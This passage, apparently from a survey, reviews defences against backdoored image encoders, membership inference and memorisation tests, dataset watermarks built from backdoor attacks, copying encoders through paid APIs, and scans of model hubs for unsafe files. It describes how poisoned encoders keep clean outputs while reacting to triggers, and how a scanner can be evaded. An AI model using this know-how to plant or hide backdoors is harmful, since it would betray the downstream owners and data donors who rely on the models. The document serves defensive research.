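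Simple imitation did not achieve this. When Han and colleagues trained the student only to match the suspect encoder's vectors and to do ordinary contrastive learning, the ASR was still 69.04%. They therefore added a term that compares the two networks layer by layer:

$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\text{vectors}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda_2\sum_l\beta_lD_l$$

$D_l$ measures how differently layer *l* of the two networks responds to each part of a picture, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The weights $\beta_l$ are based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final feature vector, and makes the student imitate the most informative layers most closely.

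Han and colleagues prove that this information never decreases from one layer to the next, and conclude that the useful knowledge lies mostly in the last layers. But this inequality holds for any network of this kind and any pictures, including triggered ones, so it cannot show where the backdoor is. The evidence that the weighting helps comes from their experiments.

Over six combinations of pre-training and downstream data, MIMIC cut BadEncoder's average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (76.3% to 76.8%). Ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder on the same clean pictures left an ASR of 17.5% and reduced accuracy to 68.2%. For the patch-poisoning attack of Saha and colleagues, MIMIC cut the ASR from 50.7% to 9.8%. Some of the remaining ASR is probably the baseline rate at which a clean model would also predict the attacker's target class. MIMIC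 also reduced the ASR when a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned.

The encoders were small ResNet-18s, and the clean set was 2,000 pictures, or 4% of a CIFAR10-sized training set. The same share of DINOv3's training set would be about 68 million pictures. Fewer might do, but the owner would still have to train a large encoder from scratch, which is what most people download one to avoid. (The *Poison-then-Hide* tests gave MIMIC a clean reference encoder as well, which the original method does not need.)

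### Comparing an encoder with trusted ones

In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare a suspect encoder with others that the owner trusts. The title refers to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models increasingly represent the same pictures as similar, even when different teams train them in different ways. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement among the trained models they compared, and almost none when the same networks had random weights. They therefore treat disagreement as evidence of tampering.

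Feature vectors from different encoders cannot be compared number by number, so the defender trains another network to score how well they match. The network receives vectors from the suspect encoder and two trusted references, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. It learns to give a low score, called the energy, to vectors from the same clean picture and a high score to vectors from different pictures. If the suspect encoder produces a banana's vector for a panda picture containing the trigger, while the references produce a panda's, the energy should be high. Because the network learns from the suspect encoder's own output, ordinary differences between unaltered encoders need not raise an alarm.

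A second version repairs the suspect encoder's vectors. It learns to remove noise from them, using the references as a guide, then replaces each incoming vector with one that fits the references better. The new vector has the same format as the original, so the owner can keep the same head.

Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal energy score is higher on average for mismatched combinations than for matched ones, by at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's vectors and the references' vectors. This minimum gap is larger when the references' vectors provide more information about the suspect encoder's normal output. If individual scores also stay close to their averages, a threshold halfway between the two averages makes few mistakes.

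This proof does not cover triggered pictures. Its mismatched combinations take the suspect encoder's vector from one random picture and the references' vectors from another. But a backdoor produces nearly the same vector for every triggered picture, and the attacker chooses that vector. If ten equally common targets have an average gap of 3, nine could have a gap of 3.3 and the tenth a gap of only 0.3, and the attacker could choose the tenth. A backdoor that makes the encoder treat one speed-limit sign as another might be hard to notice because the references would give the two signs similar vectors.

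The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and it is encouraging. Chen and colleagues planted seven kinds of backdoor in the ViT-B/16 version of the original DINO and two in that of CLIP. On DINO, repair cut the average ASR from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised the classifier's accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, to 77.47%. On CLIP, the ASR fell to 0.00%, and accuracy on triggered pictures was 54.80% after repair. The method was less effective against adversarial examples, which still succeeded 36.32% of the time. All the backdoors came from training finished encoders further on small poisoned datasets, so the tests more closely resemble an attack by someone who republishes an encoder than one by someone who contributes training data.

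The defence fails if enough of the references share the fault. To test this, the team used four references, adding AIMv2 and a vision-language model, and corrupted some of them. With one corrupted, the ASR reached 25.7% if it was SigLIP 2 and stayed at 0.0% if it was any of the other three. With both SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 corrupted, the ASR was 70.3%, even though the other two references were intact. With all four corrupted, it was 100%.

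Accuracy on clean pictures also fell to 0.0% when all four references were corrupted, although the altered encoder handles clean pictures normally. The repaired vector evidently depends far more on the references than on the encoder under repair, so an owner who uses this method is trusting the references instead of the suspect encoder.

Reference encoders can share a fault even if nobody attacked them directly. Two encoders may have learned from the same poisoned web pictures, or one may descend from the other. C-RADIOv4, for example, learned partly from DINOv3, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. Han and colleagues' failed attempt at simple imitation suggests that a student can inherit a backdoor even when it trains only on clean pictures. Comparing encoders would also tend to miss unplanned faults that they share, such as the hospital signatures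 in pathology encoders.

### What a downstream owner could run

The table compares the main methods. DeDe's figures come from Huang and colleagues' tests, and the others come from each method's inventors. For the two repair methods, the table gives the average ASR before and after repair.

| Method | Attacks tested | Suspect encoders | Detection or repair | False alarms | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
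| DECREE | BadEncoder, caption poisoning | ResNets, including a CLIP version | 99.1% of altered encoders | 1.8% of clean encoders | 15–20 seconds per small encoder | Access to weights, some pictures, a fixed and fairly small trigger |
| DeDe | BadEncoder, DRUPE, BadCLIP, BadVision | ResNets, CLIP, LLaVA's encoder | 7.0–89.0% of triggered pictures | 18.5–29.7% | Training a decoder, then 0.02–1 second per picture | Clean pictures like those used in pre-training |
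| BackdoorIDS | The same four | The same | 82.8–97.0% of triggered pictures | 17.4–28.4% | 0.03–3.2 seconds per picture | The trigger dominates until covered |
| DEFUSE | Seven backdoors | ResNet-18, CLIP ViT-B | 75.5–98.0% of triggered pictures | About 8–23%, estimated | Fine-tuning an image generator for each encoder | Clean pictures, an honest DINOv2 |
| MIMIC | BadEncoder, patch poisoning | ResNet-18 | ASR from 97.7% to 8.1%, and from 50.7% to 9.8% | Not applicable | Training a new encoder | Clean pictures, 4% of the pre-training set |
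| Platonic Defense | Nine backdoors, five adversarial attacks | DINO and CLIP ViT-B/16 | ASR from 99.2% to 3.4% on DINO | No loss of clean accuracy on DINO | Training a large extra network and running two more encoders | Clean pictures, honest references |

None of these tests used DINOv2 as the suspect encoder, though DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense used it as a trusted reference. The largest suspect encoder was the CLIP ViT-L inside LLaVA, which is about the size of DINOv3's ViT-L. Only BackdoorIDS and DeDe were tested on it. DECREE, DEFUSE, MIMIC and the Platonic Defense were all tested against some form of attacker who knew the method, but each method's inventors decided how hard that attacker would try.

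DECREE is the easiest to run, since it needs one graphics processor, a folder of pictures and the downloaded weights. An owner whose encoder fails the test has a good reason to choose another. Passing is much weaker evidence that an encoder is safe, because DECREE can miss many kinds of trigger. BackdoorIDS is nearly as easy to set up, but it rejects a fifth of ordinary pictures, which few services could tolerate.

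DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense suit a company with machine-learning staff and several graphics processors. The Platonic Defense's extra network has roughly 340 million parameters, about four times as many as the encoders it protected. Both methods also require a trusted encoder, and an owner who works with ordinary photographs could usually use that encoder in place of the suspect one. The methods make more sense when the suspect encoder works on images that the trusted one handles poorly, such as tissue slides. But a general-purpose trusted encoder may then be a poor guide to what the specialised encoder should output, and Chen and colleagues tested only everyday photographs.

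## Experiments on leaked training images and copied encoders

An encoder can cause harm even if nobody has tampered with it. Its feature vectors may reveal information about its training images, which harms the data donors. A customer of a paid service can also use the vectors to copy the encoder, which harms the model owner.

### Testing whether an encoder saw a picture

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. A photographer could use it to check whether a company trained a model on their pictures, and an attacker could use it to learn that a hospital's collection includes a certain patient's scan.

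*EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a picture was in a contrastive encoder's training set. Such tests on classifiers usually look for higher confidence on training pictures, but encoders give no confidence scores. An overfitted contrastive encoder does, however, give altered versions of a picture more similar vectors if it trained on that picture. EncoderMI therefore makes ten altered versions, gets a vector for each and computes the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs. High similarities suggest that the picture was in the training set.

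The tester learns what counts as high by training a stand-in encoder on their own pictures and fitting a small classifier to separate the pictures it was trained on from those it wasn't. The tester needs access only to the real encoder's outputs, not its weights.

On an encoder trained on CIFAR10, EncoderMI correctly classified pictures as in or out of the training set 91.4% of the time when the tester knew the kind of training data, the architecture and the training method, and 86.2% of the time when the tester knew none of these. Guessing would give 50%, because half the test pictures were from the training set. Four of the five older methods that the EncoderMI team adapted did little better than guessing.

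A photographer should treat these figures with caution. EncoderMI found 93.5% of the training pictures and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If the encoder had been trained on only one in ten of the photographer's pictures, about half of the flagged pictures would be false alarms.

The encoders had also overfitted far more than a large released model is likely to. They went through 10,000 pictures 1,600 times, whereas DINOv3's training run used each picture fewer than three times on average. EncoderMI became less accurate as the training set grew. Stopping training early also weakened the attack, but made the encoder somewhat less useful. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise attributes the weak membership signals in large language and vision-language models to huge datasets and few passes over them.

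EncoderMI tested one large released encoder, CLIP's, and reports an accuracy of 66% to 75%. Because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training set, the paper treats pictures from Google and Flickr searches as probable members. To get images that were certainly not in the training set, it stitches together pairs of other downloaded pictures. But two random crops of a stitched picture often show unrelated scenes, so the encoder would tend to give them dissimilar vectors whether or not it had trained on that picture. The reported accuracy may therefore reflect the stitching as much as membership in the training set.

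Combining evidence from many examples may work better than testing them one at a time. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), which studies encoders for heart recordings, gives each person a single score because short segments from the same person are so alike. Someone with hundreds of photographs online could likewise combine the results from those photographs.

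### What a background reveals

An encoder may also retain details of a training picture. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested this by giving an encoder only the background of a training photograph and checking whether the resulting vector revealed the foreground object. In one example, a patch of plain water was enough to recover a black swan.

A guess can be correct without memorisation, because some backgrounds reveal the object. Anyone who sees a basketball court can guess that there is a basketball. Meehan and colleagues therefore divided ImageNet into three separate parts and trained two encoders in the same way, A on one part and B on another. They took a background from A's training set, used A to find the pictures in the third part with the closest vectors, and guessed the object from those pictures' labels. They then repeated this with B,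 which had not been trained on the photograph. If both encoders lead to the right answer, the background alone probably reveals the object, but if only A does, A has probably memorised the photograph.

The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy,

$$\text{score}_p=\text{acc}_A(p)-\text{acc}_B(p)$$

where each accuracy covers the *p*% of guesses that the encoder's neighbours agree on most. Meehan and colleagues usually set *p* to 20.

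*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) tests whether encoders memorise their training photographs. It compares two encoders, A and B, by using each to guess a photograph's label from a crop of its background. A was trained on the photographs being tested, and B on a separate set. Most of the experiments used VICReg, a training method that, like BYOL, needs no negative pairs. After 1,000 passes over the training set, more than 15% of the photographs were labelled correctly only with A. Less than 5% were labelled correctly only with B, which can happen only by luck. The paper concludes that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. For the 1% of photographs with the most confident guesses, accuracy was nearly 95%. The background could also reveal more than the label. Backgrounds from badger photographs led to the right species, European or American, although ImageNet has only one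 badger class.

The usual check for overfitting, which compares a linear head's accuracy on training and test pictures, did not reveal the problem. Between 250 and 1,000 passes through the training data, the déjà vu score rose from under 10 points to over 30, while the accuracy gap hardly changed.

Most of these figures come from the projection head, which downstream owners normally don't use. Scores were much lower for the encoder's own vectors, although Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training pictures from them. An attacker would also need the exact background of a training photograph, which they could get if someone published a cropped version of a picture after the full version had entered a training set.

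The two-encoder test is impractical for released models, because few people can afford to train a second one. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replaced encoder B with a simple classifier that learns to predict objects from backgrounds. They found that the released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and the original DINO had memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 ImageNet pictures, and suggest that the larger training set helped. However, Meehan and colleagues had found that training-set size had almost no effect between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures, so other differences in training may have contributed.

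The test that uses a stand-in for encoder B is more reliable for measuring average memorisation than for judging whether a particular picture was memorised. Different stand-ins agreed only about 40% of the time on which objects could be inferred from the background, so a donor could not rely on the test to prove that an encoder had memorised their photograph.

The ranking of training methods also depends on the measure. Masked autoencoders had much higher déjà vu scores than other methods but lower scores on the measure in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024). That paper suggests reconstructing hidden patches teaches an encoder strong links between backgrounds and objects, which register as memorisation in the déjà vu test. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, found similar memorisation in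 image-text models, where a caption can reveal objects that appear in the training image but not in the caption.

These tests covered the original DINO, which was trained on ImageNet, but not DINOv2 or DINOv3. DINOv3's few passes over its data should limit memorisation. However, Meehan and colleagues also found that larger models memorised more, and DINOv3's largest model is far bigger than any they tested. Outsiders would struggle to measure how much DINOv3 memorised because Meta has not listed the Instagram pictures it used.

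### What a donor can do

Someone who objects to the use of their picture can delete it from the web, which may keep it out of future training sets. Deleting it does not change existing encoders, because its influence is spread across weights that are already fixed. To remove that influence reliably, the model owner would have to retrain the encoder without the picture. People who had downloaded the old checkpoint would still have it, along with any converted copies and distilled student models they had made.

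Regulators can order a company to delete models, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when the company Ever trained models on people's data without authorisation (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021, *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*). Such an order is much less effective once people outside the company have copies. The data donor also has to show that the company used the data, which is hard unless the law makes the company disclose it.

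Publishers can prepare for that dispute by watermarking their datasets. The publisher adds a secret pattern to some of the pictures, then later checks whether a suspect model reacts to it. Since unlabelled pictures have no labels to alter, *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, from May 2026, reused four backdoor attacks as watermarks: the pasted patch, CTRL, Noisy Alignment and BLTO, which simulates contrastive training to find an effective trigger.

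To check a model, the publisher runs *n* ordinary pictures through it and computes the average similarity of the outputs $x_i$:

$$S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

They add the pattern to the same pictures and recompute the average, *S′*. A large difference, Δ = *S′* − *S*, suggests that the model trained on the marked data, because a backdoor makes the representations of all pictures with the pattern more similar. The pattern doesn't have to change the predicted class, so even a weak backdoor can serve as a watermark.

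The table gives Δ for the feature vectors of encoders trained with SimCLR. The figure in brackets is the highest Δ among three encoders trained on other, unmarked datasets.

| Watermark | CIFAR10 marked | ImageNet-100 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 0.157 (0.043) | 0.006 (0.004) |
| CTRL | 0.315 (0.008) | 0.000 (0.000) |
| BLTO | 0.125 (0.043) | 0.217 (0.119) |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.545 (0.051) | 0.283 (0.047) |

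The patch and CTRL worked only on the small CIFAR10 images. Noisy Alignment gave the clearest signal on both datasets, but it stitches images together, which anyone looking through the data would notice. BLTO is harder to see, and its signal remained after fine-tuning on other tasks.

However, BLTO could lead to false accusations. The study recommends a BLTO threshold between 0.10 and 0.12 on ImageNet-100. Across the four training methods, three of the twelve encoders trained without the marked data scored above 0.10. A threshold of 0.12 would avoid these false positives but miss one of the four encoders trained on the marked data, which scored 0.110.

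Watermarking suits the publisher of a whole dataset better than an individual. The study's backdoor tests on CIFAR10 altered 1% of the training set, and the same share of DINOv3's training set would be about 17 million pictures. The publisher must also add the marks before releasing the data, so the method cannot help with pictures that are already online. Each of these watermarks is also a working or partly working backdoor, which honest downstream owners would inherit with the encoder.

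### Copying an encoder through a paid service

Some companies keep their encoders on their own servers and charge customers for feature vectors. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, showed that a customer can use those vectors to train a copy. The customer sends each picture *x* in a modest collection to the service once and records the vector $f_t(x)$. They then train their own encoder $f_s$ to make two distances small:

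$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_x d\big(f_t(x),f_s(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_x d\big(f_t(x),f_s(x')\big)$$

Here *x′* is an altered version of *x*, *d* is a distance and λ sets the weight of the second part. With a contrastive encoder, the vector of *x* is a good enough substitute for the vector of *x′*, so the customer does not pay for the latter.

Liu and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder with 113,000 pictures and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI had trained the original with 400 million image-text pairs and 432 hours on 592 processors. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original. The four test tasks were simple (handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and traffic signs), so the accuracy gap may be larger on harder ones. Copying the encoder behind Clarifai's paid service cost $16, whereas training and testing the four classifiers through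 the service cost $931.60.

The experiments included three defences that alter the vectors before the customer receives them. Rounding the numbers did not harm the copy. Keeping only the largest numbers, or adding carefully chosen noise, made the copy worse but also made the service worse for paying customers.

An owner who cannot prevent an encoder from being copied may still want to prove that it was. The watermarking study describes two earlier methods, SSLGuard and SSL-WM, that plant a backdoor in the encoder during training for the owner to look for later. This is easier than marking a dataset because the owner controls the training run. Dataset inference, which needs no mark, compares a suspect encoder's vectors for the owner's training pictures with its vectors for new ones, since an encoder tends to represent pictures it was trained on differently. According to the same study, its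 weakness is that it uses no secret held only by the owner, so someone else could run the same test and falsely claim the data.

Copying through queries matters less for DINOv3 and other openly released encoders, because anyone can download the weights. Their owners care more about whether users follow the licence. An ownership test could help show that a commercial service runs a particular encoder, but not that the service has broken the licence. Distillation also complicates the evidence, because a student model trained with permission may resemble its teacher as closely as a stolen copy does.

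### Leaks of the downstream owner's data

The downstream owner's labelled images can also leak, even when the owner trains only a small head on a frozen encoder. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained heads to diagnose chest X-rays with three frozen encoders: DINOv2, the radiology encoder RAD-DINO and the biomedical image-text model BiomedCLIP. For each combination, they trained 200 heads, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. They then compared the scores a patient's X-rays received from heads trained on them with the scores from heads that were not.

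The table gives two AUROC values for each head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The leakage value measures how well an attacker could tell which records the head was trained on, and the diagnosis value measures how well the head performed at diagnosis.

| Encoder | Linear head: leakage | Linear head: diagnosis | Small network: leakage | Small network: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.568 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
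| DINOv2 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.827 | 0.715 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.694 | 0.772 | 0.907 | 0.766 |

The small network leaked much more than the linear head and was no better at diagnosis. With RAD-DINO, an attacker who accepted one false alarm per 1,000 records outside the training set could identify 12.4% of the small network's training records, compared with 2.9% of the linear head's. Removing traces of sex, race and age from the feature vectors did not reduce the leak, but shorter training did. These figures assume an attacker who has the X-rays being tested and can train many similar heads.

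A tampered model can make the leak far worse. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker can alter a pre-trained model so that fine-tuning stores individual training examples in its weights, then recover those examples from the fine-tuned model. Full fine-tuning is usually advised because it may overwrite an ordinary backdoor, but it also lets a tampered encoder store the downstream owner's data, which a frozen encoder cannot do.

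## Hub-wide scans and interviews with people who reuse models

Researchers have scanned public hubs, searched the code of projects that use the models, and interviewed people who choose them. They wanted to find out how often people download altered encoders and whether anyone checks a file before using it, which the laboratory experiments can't establish.

### The hubs and their owners

Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, held about 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the main hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to NVIDIA.

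Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). It promised to keep the hub open to every developer's models and usable without Nvidia hardware. The companies still expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

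Nvidia has also published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and its researchers made C-RADIOv4, a competitor to Meta's DINOv3. After the purchase, Nvidia would control how the hub ranks and scans models from Nvidia's competitors. In its announcement, Nvidia makes promises about access and hardware, but not about ranking or scanning.

The hubs differ in how much they check. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face scans every upload for malware and leaked passwords, inspects pickle files, and runs scanners from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle, which took over TensorFlow Hub's models in 2023, does not publicly document any malware scanning and relies mainly on running models in isolated cloud notebooks. PyTorch Hub does not store models. It fetches a script from a GitHub repository to build the model and load its weights, so whoever controls the repository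 controls what users get.

### Most downloads go to a few encoders

The table gives monthly downloads of some well-known encoders, taken from Hugging Face pages saved on different dates.

| Encoder | Monthly downloads | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8,280,000 | June 2026 |
| DINOv2 base | 7,080,000 | April 2025 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 395,000 | June 2026 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 194,000 | March 2026 |
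| DINOv2 base, version with registers | 142,000 | August 2026 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 110,000 | March 2026 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-L | 5,390 | March 2026 |

Users tend to settle on one size within each family. According to Hugging Face's *Dinov2*, the base model accounted for 9.19 million of the 11.3 million monthly downloads of DINOv2's four sizes in early 2025, or 81%. People also keep using old encoders. In June 2026, CLIP ViT-L/14 had 21 times as many downloads as DINOv3's ViT-L. Hugging Face showed 395,000 downloads for the DINOv3 model, down from about 502,000 in September 2025.

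These figures count file requests, not people, so an automated test that fetches a fresh copy for every run can add thousands of downloads. They also exclude people who get an encoder elsewhere, for example through PyTorch Hub, which Meta uses to distribute DINOv2.

Because encoder downloads are concentrated in a few dozen checkpoints, a fault in one official checkpoint could affect many products. The concentration also makes checking easier, because carefully examining those checkpoints would cover a large share of all encoder downloads. Checking them would do little for someone who needs a specialised encoder with a few hundred users.

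### Copies that lose their history

Meta asks people for their name, date of birth, country and employer before they can download DINOv3. Copies posted under other account names may let users avoid the form. These copies have few downloads, but they show how the record of a file's origin can be lost on a hub.

Hugging Face shows a model's ancestry in a "model tree", which it builds from a tag that the uploader writes. One copy of the ViT-L encoder has a tag naming Meta's 7-billion-parameter model as its base. That tag is reasonable for the original, which Meta distilled from the larger model, but it makes the copy look like a sibling of Meta's ViT-L instead of a duplicate. The uploader had copied it from another private account. The file history starts with the copying, and the only trace of that account is an automatic message there. Someone who downloaded the files and uploaded them by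 hand would not leave even that message.

Another copy, Hugging Face's *Model Card for DINOv3*, had nine downloads in a month. Its tag names the 7-billion-parameter model, its example code loads the much smaller ViT-S+, and its description covers all twelve DINOv3 models without specifying which of them the repository contains.

The older DINOv2 has the same problem. The tag on one converted copy, Hugging Face's *dinov2 base*, lists Meta's original but not the account whose conversion it appears to reproduce. A copy of the large model, Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (large-sized model) trained using DINOv2*, links to the research paper but has no model tree.

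Example code on copied pages can also mislead people who want to test a copy. The code on the ViT-L copy's page downloads Meta's official file, and the code on the converted DINOv2 copy's page downloads from the earlier converter's account. Anyone who runs either example unchanged is testing a different repository from the one they are reading about.

An exact copy is easy to verify because its weights file should have the same checksum as Meta's. A conversion is harder to verify because it stores the weights differently and may produce slightly different outputs. According to the Hugging Face page for *vit large patch16 dinov3.lvd1689m*, for instance, timm calculates some position values at a higher precision than Meta does, which causes small numerical differences. Comparing feature vectors for ordinary pictures would not rule out a BadEncoder backdoor, since the attack keeps those vectors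 close to the originals. A safer check is to convert Meta's file again and compare the weights.

Researchers also use these tags to study model families. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used them to build family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's licence, and that model descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates. Trees on this scale are useful for finding broad patterns like these, but they are less reliable for tracing an individual encoder, because a wrong tag puts a copy on the wrong branch and a missing tag leaves it out of the tree.

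### When a scanner flags a file

Most hub-wide scans look for files that could run code on the user's computer. Pickle files are the main concern, and they remain common even though safer formats exist. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). The sample excludes older models such as CLIP and DINOv2, regardless of their popularity.

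Hugging Face had a valid scan result for 8,859 of these files. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The most downloaded file labelled "caution" was one of Nvidia's own, with 1.5 million downloads a month.

A flag means that a scanner found something that could be dangerous, not necessarily an attack. Harmless pickle files often call some of the same functions that an attacker would use. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, on 706 files that they judged harmless, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.1%). All 21 files with the "unsafe" label were among the 706 they judged harmless. Some uploads to hubs are malicious, but they may rarely become popular enough to enter a sample like this one.

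Scanners also miss things. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, could read only 69.8% of the files in the same tests. Qin and colleagues also found a way to hide a dangerous function from it by changing Python's list of shortcuts while the file loads. Their scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then examines how the file uses each function. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Many of the malicious files reproduced known attacks, including the one the team had found, so new attacks may be harder to catch.

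Loading a model can be risky even without pickle. Digregorio and colleagues looked for flaws in loading methods that are advertised as secure and can restore a complete model from one file. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let an attacker run code, including some in the "safe mode" of the Keras library. Some of these methods describe the model in JSON, a plain text format that contains no program code. But the library builds the model from that description, and an attacker can write one that makes it build something harmful. DINOv3's safetensors files give an attacker much less to exploit.

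### Flagged models in other people's code

A dangerous file does harm only if someone loads it, so Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for projects that use flagged models. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI had already scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so it had flagged roughly 1% of what it scanned.

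| Place searched | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These figures measure possible exposure, since a project may mention a model without ever loading it. The most frequently mentioned model on the list, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. On the other hand, the search misses projects that build a model's name while the program runs.

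A text classifier that sorts reviews by sentiment is a more worrying example. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which used safetensors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the flaw may have spread to some of the other 20, because scanners had raised warnings about several of them.

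The wider figures show little sign that flaws usually pass from parent models to the models built on them. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 have a parent that is also flagged. The problem more often seems to arise when someone saves or uploads a new file. Harmful code in a pickle file can run on the fine-tuner's computer, but it normally disappears when they save only the new weights. A learned backdoor can remain in those weights, even if they are saved as safetensors.

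### Loading a model by name

The same study examined how programmers load flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. For each file, the team drew a graph of how the model's name moves through the program, then used software to find the structures that recurred most often. They found 195 distinct patterns and sorted them into four groups.

In the simplest group, the program passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads it. In another, it first stores the name in a variable. Some programs pass the name through a function the programmer wrote, and others load the model only after checking a practical condition, such as whether the file is already on the computer. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's checksum or origin.

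This is good evidence that checks are uncommon, but not proof that nobody makes them. The software looked for frequent structures, so it could easily miss a check that a few programmers each wrote in their own way. A company might also verify a model once and store it on its own server, leaving no sign in the code. Nguyen and colleagues studied only flagged models, so their results cannot show whether people who use DINOv3 are more careful.

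The team then checked whether programs loaded the flagged models in a way that would expose the programs to the flaw. Of 554 places in the code where this was possible, 553 lacked the relevant protection. In 272 of them, the programmer used a loading function that Nguyen and colleagues class as having no safeguards. In another 261, the programmer had turned off a safeguard or not asked for it.

The last figure probably overstates the danger. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default restricted what pickle files can do, so a program that omits the setting may be safe on a recent installation. Another 48 places explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run, which newer defaults would not prevent.

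Nguyen and colleagues cite January 2026 work by Siddiq, Romel and colleagues on the risk of remote code execution across several hosting sites. That work also found that unsafe formats remained common even though safer ones were available.

### Why file scans miss learned backdoors

Protect AI's "backdoor" category is narrower than the term's meaning in the laboratory attacks, covering only hidden changes to a model's architecture. For example, an attacker might add a branch to the network that detects a trigger and overrides the normal answer. A scanner can find such a branch because it adds operations that the model should not have.

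BadEncoder changes the values of a model's weights but adds no operations, so an altered ViT-L has the same 24 blocks and the same number of weights as a clean one. A scanner that checks for unsafe functions would correctly pass the file, because loading it is safe.

For the pickle version of Meta's official DINOv2 base model, Hugging Face's *dinov2-base* shows the scan label "Safe" and a list of the three Python components that the file uses. Neither shows how the model responds to pictures. Scan coverage can also be incomplete. In April 2025, Protect AI's *facebook / dinov2-base* listed twelve versions of the repository and marked three of them "Never scanned", including an upload of the model itself.

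Nguyen's team traced 289 flagged models in code and found no "backdoor" flags among them. That result concerns architecture and does not show how many models on the hub have backdoors in their weights. The team also states that the scanner does not cover data poisoning.

A hub could run a tool such as DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes all pictures look alike to an encoder. Suppose the hub had 10,000 small encoders and attackers had altered ten of them. At 20 seconds each, one graphics processor could test them all in about 56 hours. If DECREE's original error rates held, it would find nearly all ten but also flag about 180 clean encoders. Only about one in 19 flagged encoders would be altered.

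Those error rates are optimistic for today's vision transformers, because they come from ResNets with strong backdoors. The false-alarm rate is also based on only two mistakes among 111 clean encoders, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

Sorting false alarms from real attacks would be harder for encoders than for pickle files. An expert can read a pickle file's instructions and work out what they do, as Qin's team did. With a flagged encoder, the expert has only an odd pattern and a set of similar feature vectors, which a clean encoder can sometimes produce too. The hub would need further evidence, such as a trusted original to compare with the suspect file, before accusing an uploader.

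### How people choose a model

Scans of code show what people do but not why. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who used Hugging Face. The interviews identified provenance, reproducibility and portability as useful things to know about a model. The practitioners struggled with missing information, with models that performed worse than their publishers claimed, and with security and other risks.

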